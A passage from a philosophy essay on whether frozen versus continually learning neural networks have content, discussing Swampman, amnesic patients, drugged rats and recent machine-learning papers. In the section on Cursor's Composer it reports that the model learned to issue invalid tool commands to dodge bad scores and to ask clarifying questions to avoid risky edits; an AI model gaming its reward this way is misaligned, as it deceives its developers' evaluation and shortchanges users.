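| Best memory policy, fixed weights | 49.4% |
| Best memory policy with reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

(In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it is also given a successful attempt or feedback.) An agent with fixed weights can therefore improve a lot with experience, and in this experiment memory helped more than changing the weights did. But the result comes from one fairly small model. By contrast, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, found that on one adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later cases than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that the best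 method depends on what is changing, for instance whether an agent meets new subjects or old facts go out of date.

It is less clear that the agent in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment detected its own errors. Under the best memory policy, the benchmark's grader marked which attempts had succeeded, and a fixed rule saved at most one successful attempt per task until the memory was full. So the agent improved mainly by reusing what had worked. The agent with memory also became less careful on the database tasks, where it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query to check it. Reinforcement learning helped restore this checking.

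The effect of a written memory on content also depends on whether we consider the whole system or only component D. When the duck detector uses its record to answer "no" for a shiny decoy, D still fires as it did before, but the larger system uses D's response differently. Buckner attributes his more ambitious contents to whole animals rather than their components, so he could say that the agent's final judgement is about ducks while D is only about things that look like ducks. That seems reasonable, provided the agent collects evidence and updates its record without someone else marking its answers.

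One might call a record of this kind external memory and not learning, as Hoel does with chat transcripts, but a separate store isn't enough to show that a system doesn't learn. According to Transformer, the human hippocampus stores new memories quickly in relatively separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes more gradually. Shea describes networks that replay stored episodes to train their weights. An agent whose notes never affect its weights has something like the fast part of this arrangement without the slow part.

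### A network that updates itself while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a language model whose weights change as it reads. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In a standard model, each new token attends to every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Their model attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens and stores information from earlier ones in its weights.

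As the model reads, it predicts each next token, and the software calculates the loss as in training. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the software updates the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient

The gradient measures how the loss on those tokens would change with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. A text of 128,000 tokens gives 128 updates. Updating all the weights made training unstable, so Tandon and colleagues updated only some of the non-attention layers in the last quarter of the network. They put a fixed layer beside each one that changes, to protect what the model learned in training.

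The starting weights mattered because this model had to predict well after updating them, whereas normal training produces weights that predict well as they are. During training, Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the updates on each text as they would run in use, then adjusted the starting weights according to how well the updated model had done. They tested the effect in a small network with no attention, which could retain information about earlier words only by changing its weights. The updates hardly helped when the network started with ordinary weights, but with the specially trained ones it did almost as well as a network with full attention.

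The main model, which has 3 billion weights, kept the same advantage over a full-attention model as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it was 2.7 times as fast. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two alternatives that use a constant amount of computation per token, fell behind as texts grew longer. In a comparison of smaller models, the updates reduced the average loss from 2.827 to 2.805, a modest gain equivalent to giving the correct token about 2% more probability.

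This system meets several of Buckner's requirements. It compares its own predictions with what comes next, without anyone marking its answers, and the errors change its weights. It also shows that a network can be prepared to learn, not merely trainable. If someone switched off the updates, the starting weights would still be the ones that training had selected because the network learns well from them. The case for a masked learning disposition is therefore stronger for a frozen copy of this network than for the duck detector.

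But changes to a model's weights don't have to last. In Tandon and colleagues' method, the model starts each new text from the same weights, so it loses what it learned from the previous one. An agent with fixed weights can keep written notes for much longer. So if learning has to last, we can't tell whether a system learns just from whether its weights change.

Once the model's own output fills a batch, the software trains the model on that output too. If the model has written that a decoy quacked, the update makes it better at predicting sentences like that one. The error signal then measures how surprising the model's own words were, and gives no independent evidence about whether they were true.

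Feng and colleagues have made this sort of learning easier to add to existing models. Their method updates one set of weights that nearly all language models already contain, and it doesn't require training a model from scratch. But a frozen model still can't learn until the method is added.

### When the developers do the learning

A company can also collect a model's mistakes and train a new version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unusually fast cycle for Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. Cursor deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of users' interactions, and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The whole process takes about five hours. In Cursor's own tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits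 were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Each version is frozen while people use it, but the series of versions learns from experience. The model doesn't need to detect its own errors, because users react to them and the company's software interprets those reactions. That software can also be wrong. At first it discarded any example in which the model had tried to use a tool with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

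So the company's engineers help keep the learning on course. This makes the cycle a poor basis for a theory of content, because the engineers already have thoughts about what the model should do. They have the same role as the keeper who marks the duck detector's answers, and Buckner excludes that kind of supervision. Similarly, a manufacturer can learn from complaints and redesign its fuel gauges without any of the gauges learning anything.

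The comparison with gauges is a little unfair to Composer, because each new version comes from adjusting the weights of the last one, so a state in Monday's version may have a clear descendant in Tuesday's. If a company trains a successor from scratch, perhaps with a different number of layers, the successor may have no state that we could call D. The company has still corrected the error, but by replacing the state that caused it. It would be strange if D meant "duck" because another network, built later, will be better at recognising ducks.

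### Forgetting

New learning can also damage what a network has already learned. Shea explains that a trained network stores all its learning in the same set of weights. Changing those weights to improve the response to one kind of input can therefore worsen the response to another. When the loss is sudden and severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

The version of the duck detector that describes objects by outline and plastic shine shows how this happens. Ducks are (1, 0), decoys are (1, 1), and its coefficients of (1, 0) predict a quack of strength 1 from both. Suppose the ducks leave for the winter and only decoys remain. The first silent decoy produces an error of 1, and a gradient step of size 0.5 changes the coefficients to

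(1, 0) − 0.5 × 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The predicted quack for a decoy is now 0, which is right. But for a duck it has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the network received no evidence about ducks. The update changed the outline and shine coefficients equally because the error could have come from either.

Mixing in examples of ducks would prevent this, since coefficients of (1, −1) are right for both. Fallah and colleagues' system similarly stores past experiences and trains on them again. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results for language models than earlier research would suggest. Much of that research assumed that new training data would have nothing in common with the old, but a new web crawl contains many of the same pages as the last one. How much a model forgets therefore depends partly on how much of the old environment remains in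 the new data.

Stopping some kinds of learning is another way to protect old knowledge. Shea suggests that critical periods in human development, after which certain kinds of learning become harder, may have evolved to prevent catastrophic forgetting. If so, brains also normally lose some flexibility, and this may help them keep the abilities they have.

### Can continued learning make content less stable?

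Forward-looking theories make content depend on what the system is learning to track, which can change. When the ducks leave the pond, nothing in the learning copy's experience makes D track ducks better. If the relevant environment is the winter pond, D may no longer mean "duck" in that copy, though it did in autumn. Buckner could avoid this by counting the whole year as the environment, but he would need a reason to choose a year rather than a season. The frozen copy doesn't have this problem on a history-based theory, because its training ended before the ducks left.

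On history-based theories, continued training can give a state new functions. Cursor's model Composer may be an example. Cursor wanted it to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, but at one point it learned to use these questions to put off risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. If some internal state triggers the questions, that state might at first have had the function of indicating an ambiguous request, and later have acquired the function of indicating an edit that was likely to earn a bad score. This is speculation, because Jackson and colleagues describe only the model's behaviour. But if it is right, the state's content changed while the model was in regular use, and users would have had no obvious way to tell.

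A change like this isn't necessarily a fault. A child's concept of a cat should become more accurate, and a system that could never revise its states would keep all its mistakes. It matters whether learning makes a state track the same thing better or makes it track something else. To tell which has happened, we need to identify the same state after the weights have changed.

Recognising the same representation at a later time is easy in a frozen model, because a probe that finds D in today's activations will find it next year. In a learning network, the pattern of activation that once responded to ducks may spread to other parts of the network, or split into separate patterns for the outline and the feathers. Buckner's definition depends on what a representation will come to indicate if learning revises it, so it assumes that we can recognise the representation afterwards. We can't do this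 by looking for a later state that is about ducks, because the theory is supposed to explain what makes a state about ducks. Researchers could follow the state through each small update and check that it still plays a similar part in producing the answer, but after enough updates there may be no definite answer about which state is D.

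## What do cases that separate past learning from the ability to learn show?

The frozen copy of the duck detector learned in the past but, on one description, can no longer learn. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described the opposite case. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by chance its molecules form an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman has never learned anything, but he has the same kind of brain as Davidson, so he seems just as able to learn. A set of randomly generated weights that was never adjusted would have neither a history of learning nor the ability to learn.

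The table shows what simple versions of the two types of theory imply about these cases. The entries for forward-looking theories use the strict reading of Buckner's definition, under which a system that can't improve loses ambitious contents such as "duck".

| Case | Learned in the past? | Can learn now? | Content on a history-based theory? | Ambitious content on a forward-looking theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
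| Learning copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen copy | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Swampman | No | Apparently | No | Apparently |
| Chance-made frozen weights | No | No | No | No |

### Swampman and the replies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, not even Davidson's closest friends would notice if Swampman replaced him. The paper *What really lives in the swamp* adds that Swampman would come into existence thinking he had been in a seminar room a moment ago, and that he could discuss the job market if we asked him whether he should try for a job as a philosopher. Yet standard history-based theories imply that none of his thoughts are about anything, so even his thought that he was just in a seminar room isn't false. Many people find this very hard to believe.

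Karen Neander tries to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we habitually assume that such things have functions. She thinks we wrongly make the same assumption about Swampman.

Ruth Millikan argues that science groups things by whatever explains their similarities. People are alike because of their common history, but Swampman resembles them by accident, so he doesn't belong to the same kind. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, develops this argument for representation. He lists features that tend to go together in animals that represent things, such as recognising a leopard from different angles, using intermediate representations such as edges, and fine-tuning responses by learning. Papineau says these features go together because of similar selective pressures rather than common ancestry, since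 eyes and other sensory systems have evolved separately many times. He concludes that a history of selection is the essence of representation, much as being H2O is the essence of water.

Peter Schulte objected that H2O explains how a sample of water behaves, whereas Swampman's states have no history and still do everything ours do. Papineau answers that an essence has to explain why certain features occur together across the members of a kind, but need not explain how each member produces them.

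If Papineau is right, being unable to learn shouldn't stop the frozen copy from having content. It lacks one of the typical features of the kind he describes, but a swallow that can no longer fly also lacks a typical feature and still belongs among the animals that selection shaped to catch insects in the air. It is harder to say whether a trained network belongs to Papineau's kind at all, since he defines it by natural selection on animals. But he allows that selection among neural connections within a lifetime may also produce functions, and training a network is fairly similar.

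Papineau had given a different defence in an earlier paper, *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, had asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat if they had no thoughts. Papineau agreed that it would be wrong. He said that our moral concern follows the role that beliefs and desires play, whatever fills it. In the actual world, states with a history of selection fill that role, and a merely possible exception doesn't show otherwise. But he conceded that actual exceptions would threaten the theory, and that it would be false if many Swamppeople existed. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, tries to make the Swampman objection using only real organisms.

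Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no content at first but thinks he soon acquires some. As Landau and Keren explain, this happens once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Shea denies him content before then because content explains success and failure, and at first nothing makes one outcome a success rather than another. In his example, chance produces two macaques, one that grasps the grapes it sees and one that always grasps 15 degrees to their right. Until grasping grapes has fed the first macaque or taught it something, Shea sees no substantial sense in which it is getting things right and the other isn't.

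Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that a single act could be enough for content. He imagines a duplicate of himself appearing just as he is about to shoo away a fly. If there is a fly near the duplicate too, the duplicate follows it with his eyes and keeps waving his hand, and Lalor thinks the duplicate's states are then about the fly. But if something moved the duplicate to a different planet at every instant, his states would have no time to become tied to any surroundings and would be about nothing. Lalor reports that Neander, by contrast, holds that without an evolutionary history Swampman can only "replica-learn". If she is right, the table's entry that he can apparently learn is wrong.

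### Is the frozen model the same problem in reverse?

Swampman is a problem for history-based theories because he seems to have thoughts, and the frozen copy may be a similar problem for Buckner because it seems to be wrong about decoys. But the frozen copy loses less content than Swampman, because the strict reading of Buckner still gives it the content "looks like a duck", while a standard history-based theory denies Swampman any content.

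Buckner can't use Papineau's defence that the awkward case is imaginary, because people use frozen models every day. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, mostly accepts that Swampman's thoughts don't refer to anything, on the grounds that his existence would take a thermodynamic miracle, whereas freezing a model only takes a decision to stop training it.

A version of Shea's defence is more promising. Buckner could say that the frozen copy doesn't respond to its mistakes in any lasting way, so there is no such response for the content "duck" to explain.

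*What really lives in the swamp* suggests a way to check whether a theory includes something unnecessary. Suppose we send Swampman to one neuroscience lab and Davidson to another, without telling the scientists who is who. Both labs would use the same methods to explain how their visitor remembers things or finds his way around, and their explanations would work equally well. The paper concludes that such explanations don't rely on the subject's history, so we shouldn't define representation in terms of history. It accepts that history matters for explaining how a brain came to be organised as it is, but treats that as a separate project.

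We can make the same comparison between the frozen copy and the learning copy. If each lab shows its network one decoy and traces the activations that lead to "yes", the explanations will be identical. If the labs show the networks a thousand decoys and let them find out that none of the decoys quacks, the results will differ. The ability to learn therefore affects what a system will do, whereas Swampman's lack of a history doesn't affect what he will do. This gives forward-looking theorists a better reason to think that the factor they emphasise helps explain behaviour. But the ability to learn mainly explains how a network's answers change, and neither lab needs it to explain the first answer.

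Swampman is also a problem for Buckner's own theory. Buckner's definition requires "properly functioning" learning, and if proper functioning depends on past selection, Swampman's learning doesn't qualify. He could then correct his mistakes exactly as Davidson does and still have no ambitious content.

One response is a theory of function that doesn't depend on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bence Nanay's proposal that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Critics object that far too many things would help an organism in some situation. It is also unclear how to apply the proposal to a network, which isn't an organism and has no fitness in the usual sense.

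### Copies and coincidences

In the Swampman story, nobody and nothing copied Swampman from Davidson. Developers, however, copy trained networks all the time. When a company loads a trained model onto a thousand servers, the copies are alike because they come from the same file, whose weights are the result of training. On history-based theories, every copy can therefore have the same content. Papineau makes a similar point about copies of *Moby Dick*, which all begin with the same words because they derive from one original.

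Suppose a hardware fault during copying changes one weight, so that in that copy D fires for swans instead of ducks. On a history-based theory, D still has the function of detecting ducks but is failing to perform it, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin. If a random-number generator happened to produce the same faulty file, the theory implies that D would have no function to fail at.

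Such a coincidence is less far-fetched for a very small network. The simplest version of the duck detector has just two coefficients, 1 and 0. If a computer picks each coefficient at random from −1, 0 and 1, it has a one in nine chance of producing that detector. For a network with 1,000 weights and three possible values for each, the chance of producing a particular set is

1 / 3^1000 ≈ 1 / 10^477

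Many other sets of weights might work just as well, but an exact chance duplicate of a large trained model is about as imaginary as Swampman. Such a duplicate of the tiny two-coefficient model is easy to make, so a history theorist can't dismiss it as imaginary. They would probably have to say that two coefficients are too simple to represent anything, wherever they came from.

An engineer might make a detector by generating a few dozen random pairs of coefficients, trying them on pond one and keeping the best. This is a crude form of selection, since the chosen detector is in use because it worked. On a history-based theory, it could have a function that an identical, untested detector lacks. That seems reasonable if content is supposed to explain why the engineer is using this detector and not another, but much less so if content is supposed to explain how the detector produces its answers,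 because both detectors produce them in the same way.

Papineau discusses a similar case from David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Surgeons plan to use a designed brain implant to restore a patient's ability to form certain beliefs, but they accidentally insert an exact replica that formed by chance overnight. Papineau agrees that it would be absurd for the patient to complain that her implant has no history, but he says the patient cares about the role the implant plays, not what fills that role. Similarly, a customer's happiness with a duck detector that formed by chance would show only that the detector was useful.

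A chance-made implant can later acquire a history inside a living patient. Shea thinks Swampman could soon come to have contents, either by learning or by acquiring functions through processes that keep him alive. Chance-made weights that stay frozen can't acquire functions in either way. On his account, they could get a function only if someone selected them or designed a system around them.

### A learner paused for a minute

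Suppose the developers switch off the learning copy's weight updates from noon until 12:01. During that minute a decoy floats past, and D fires. If we apply the strict reading moment by moment, D means only "looks like a duck" until 12:01, and then means "duck" again. Hardly anyone would accept that content comes and goes like this. These changes in content would also happen constantly, because even the language model that updates itself while reading changes its weights only at intervals.

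So a system must be able to keep its ability to learn while nothing in it changes. It is hard to say for how long, since the developers could extend the pause to a night, a year or forever. At 30 seconds past noon, a copy that will resume learning in half a minute and a copy that never will could be in the same state. As with the archived models, either D's content depends on what the developers do later, or a permanently frozen copy can mean "duck" too, at least while its training software remains attached.

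The pause has one lasting effect, which is that the copy will never learn from that decoy unless the software keeps a record of that minute. But people also miss chances to learn whenever they are distracted. Buckner's theory is about what a learner tends to do over many revisions, so one missed lesson shouldn't affect what D means.

Transient global amnesia is a similar case in people. A person suddenly stops forming lasting memories, usually for several hours, and then recovers. During the episode they may ask the same question every few minutes, but they still recognise their family and can hold a conversation. It would be very implausible to say that their concept of a duck shrinks to "looks like a duck" during the episode and expands again when they recover.

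### People who can't form new memories

Other people permanently lose much of their ability to learn. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both medial temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from the brain of Henry Molaison (known as H.M.), who was 27 and had severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957), by Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner, reports that H.M.'s IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and that he remembered his early life well. But he seemed to forget new events almost as soon as his attention moved elsewhere. In April 1955 he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27.

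H.M. was wrong about his age, and telling him the right answer wouldn't have corrected him for long. We would still naturally say he had a false belief. A frozen language model makes a similar mistake when it gives the year its training data ends as the current year.

H.M. could still learn some things. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he made fewer and fewer errors, although he didn't remember having done the task before.

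Edmond Teng and Larry Squire studied another patient, E.P., in *Memory for places learned long ago is intact after hippocampal damage* (1999). A viral infection had damaged his medial temporal lobes on both sides. Teng and Squire asked him how to get from place to place in the part of California where he grew up, which he had left more than 50 years earlier. They also asked him to find alternative routes if the most direct one were blocked, and to point towards landmarks. He did at least as well as people of a similar age who had also grown up there and moved away. But he couldn't describe his current neighbourhood, because he had moved there after becoming amnesic.

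E.P.'s success with the alternative routes suggests that he had more than a list of memorised directions. If the town had closed a bridge since he left, he might have directed someone over it, and we would naturally say that his mental map was out of date. The map would have been out of date even if he could never have remembered the closure.

### Rats with blocked plasticity

Researchers can use drugs to interfere with learning temporarily. The drug AP5 blocks NMDA receptors, proteins that help to trigger some lasting changes in the strength of connections between neurons. In a 1986 *Nature* paper, Richard Morris and colleagues reported on rats that received AP5 directly into the brain while learning to find a platform in a pool. The platform was always in the same place, but it was hidden just below the surface of cloudy water, so the rats had to find it from cues around the room.

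The researchers then removed the platform and recorded where the rats searched for it. A rat that didn't know where the platform had been would spend about 25% of its time in the correct quarter of the pool. The drugged rats searched there much less than the control rats. They could still learn to choose between two visible platforms by their appearance, so the drug hadn't stopped them from seeing, swimming or learning some things. A mirror-image form of AP5 that has little effect on NMDA receptors didn't impair learning.

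In a 1989 paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, Morris found that rats given the drug AP5 after learning the platform's position showed little impairment and still searched in the right place. The drug seems to interfere with learning a new position much more than with using one they already know.

David Bannerman and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 1995 that AP5 caused little impairment in a new pool if the rats had already learned to find a platform in a different one. The drug may therefore interfere less with learning a particular place than with learning how to do this sort of task. In a 1999 study in *Hippocampus*, Robert Steele and Morris moved the platform to a new place each day. Drugged rats could return to that day's place after a delay of 15 seconds, but did badly after 20 minutes or two hours. This is a little like in-context learning, since the rats could briefly use new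 information that they failed to store.

### Do scientists' explanations count as evidence?

Neuroscientists say that a drugged rat remembers where the platform was, or that E.P. remembers his home town, without first checking whether the rat or E.P. could revise the memory. Rosa Cao points out in the abstract of a talk that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists also posit representations freely without mentioning evolutionary history. She takes this to suggest that the concept of representation we want is about how a system works now.

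This practice is evidence if the reason to posit representations is that they explain how people and animals do things. *What really lives in the swamp* compares the reasoning to studies in which researchers remove part of an animal's brain. If the animal still does a task just as well and in the same way, the missing part probably wasn't contributing. Similarly, if rats can use an old memory while AP5 blocks their NMDA receptors, using the memory probably doesn't depend on the kind of plasticity the drug blocks.

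As the paper says, an animal might compensate by doing the task in a new way. How scientists talk also isn't decisive by itself. The paper notes that people model traffic as a fluid without thinking that it is one, and a neuroscientist might likewise talk about representations without thinking that the brain literally has them.

Scientists' explanations also leave the exact content fairly open. A drugged rat's memory could be about the platform, the place where swimming stops or a position relative to the walls, and the rat would search the same quarter of the pool in each case. The experiments are therefore better evidence that some content survives than that a particular, richer content does. They also don't show that history is irrelevant. Researchers say the rat is looking for the platform partly because they know how they trained it. A lab that received the rat without records would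 see it circling over empty water and would need further tests to find out what it was looking for. Scientists studying Swampman would likewise need more tests than scientists studying Davidson with his records. A history theorist could say that the rat's training records describe what makes its memory about the platform, but they could also just be good evidence of how its brain works now.

The main problem with comparing these subjects to a frozen network is that none of them had completely lost the ability to learn. H.M. learned to trace the star, and the drugged rats learned to tell platforms apart. AP5 blocks only one kind of receptor, and its effect wears off. A defender of the strict reading could say that all these subjects keep their ambitious contents because they can still improve.

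That reply works only if the remaining learning could correct the memory. Getting better at tracing a star wouldn't have told H.M. his age or corrected an outdated memory of a town's layout. But slow learning of the right kind may sometimes survive. Suzanne Corkin reported in 2002 that H.M. could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into several years after his operation and lived in for a long time. E.P., whose damage was more extensive, hadn't learned the layout of his new neighbourhood after several years there. If the strict reading were right, an error in H.M.'s idea of his house might be a mistake about the house, while E.P.'s directions over a closed bridge might not be a mistake about the town.
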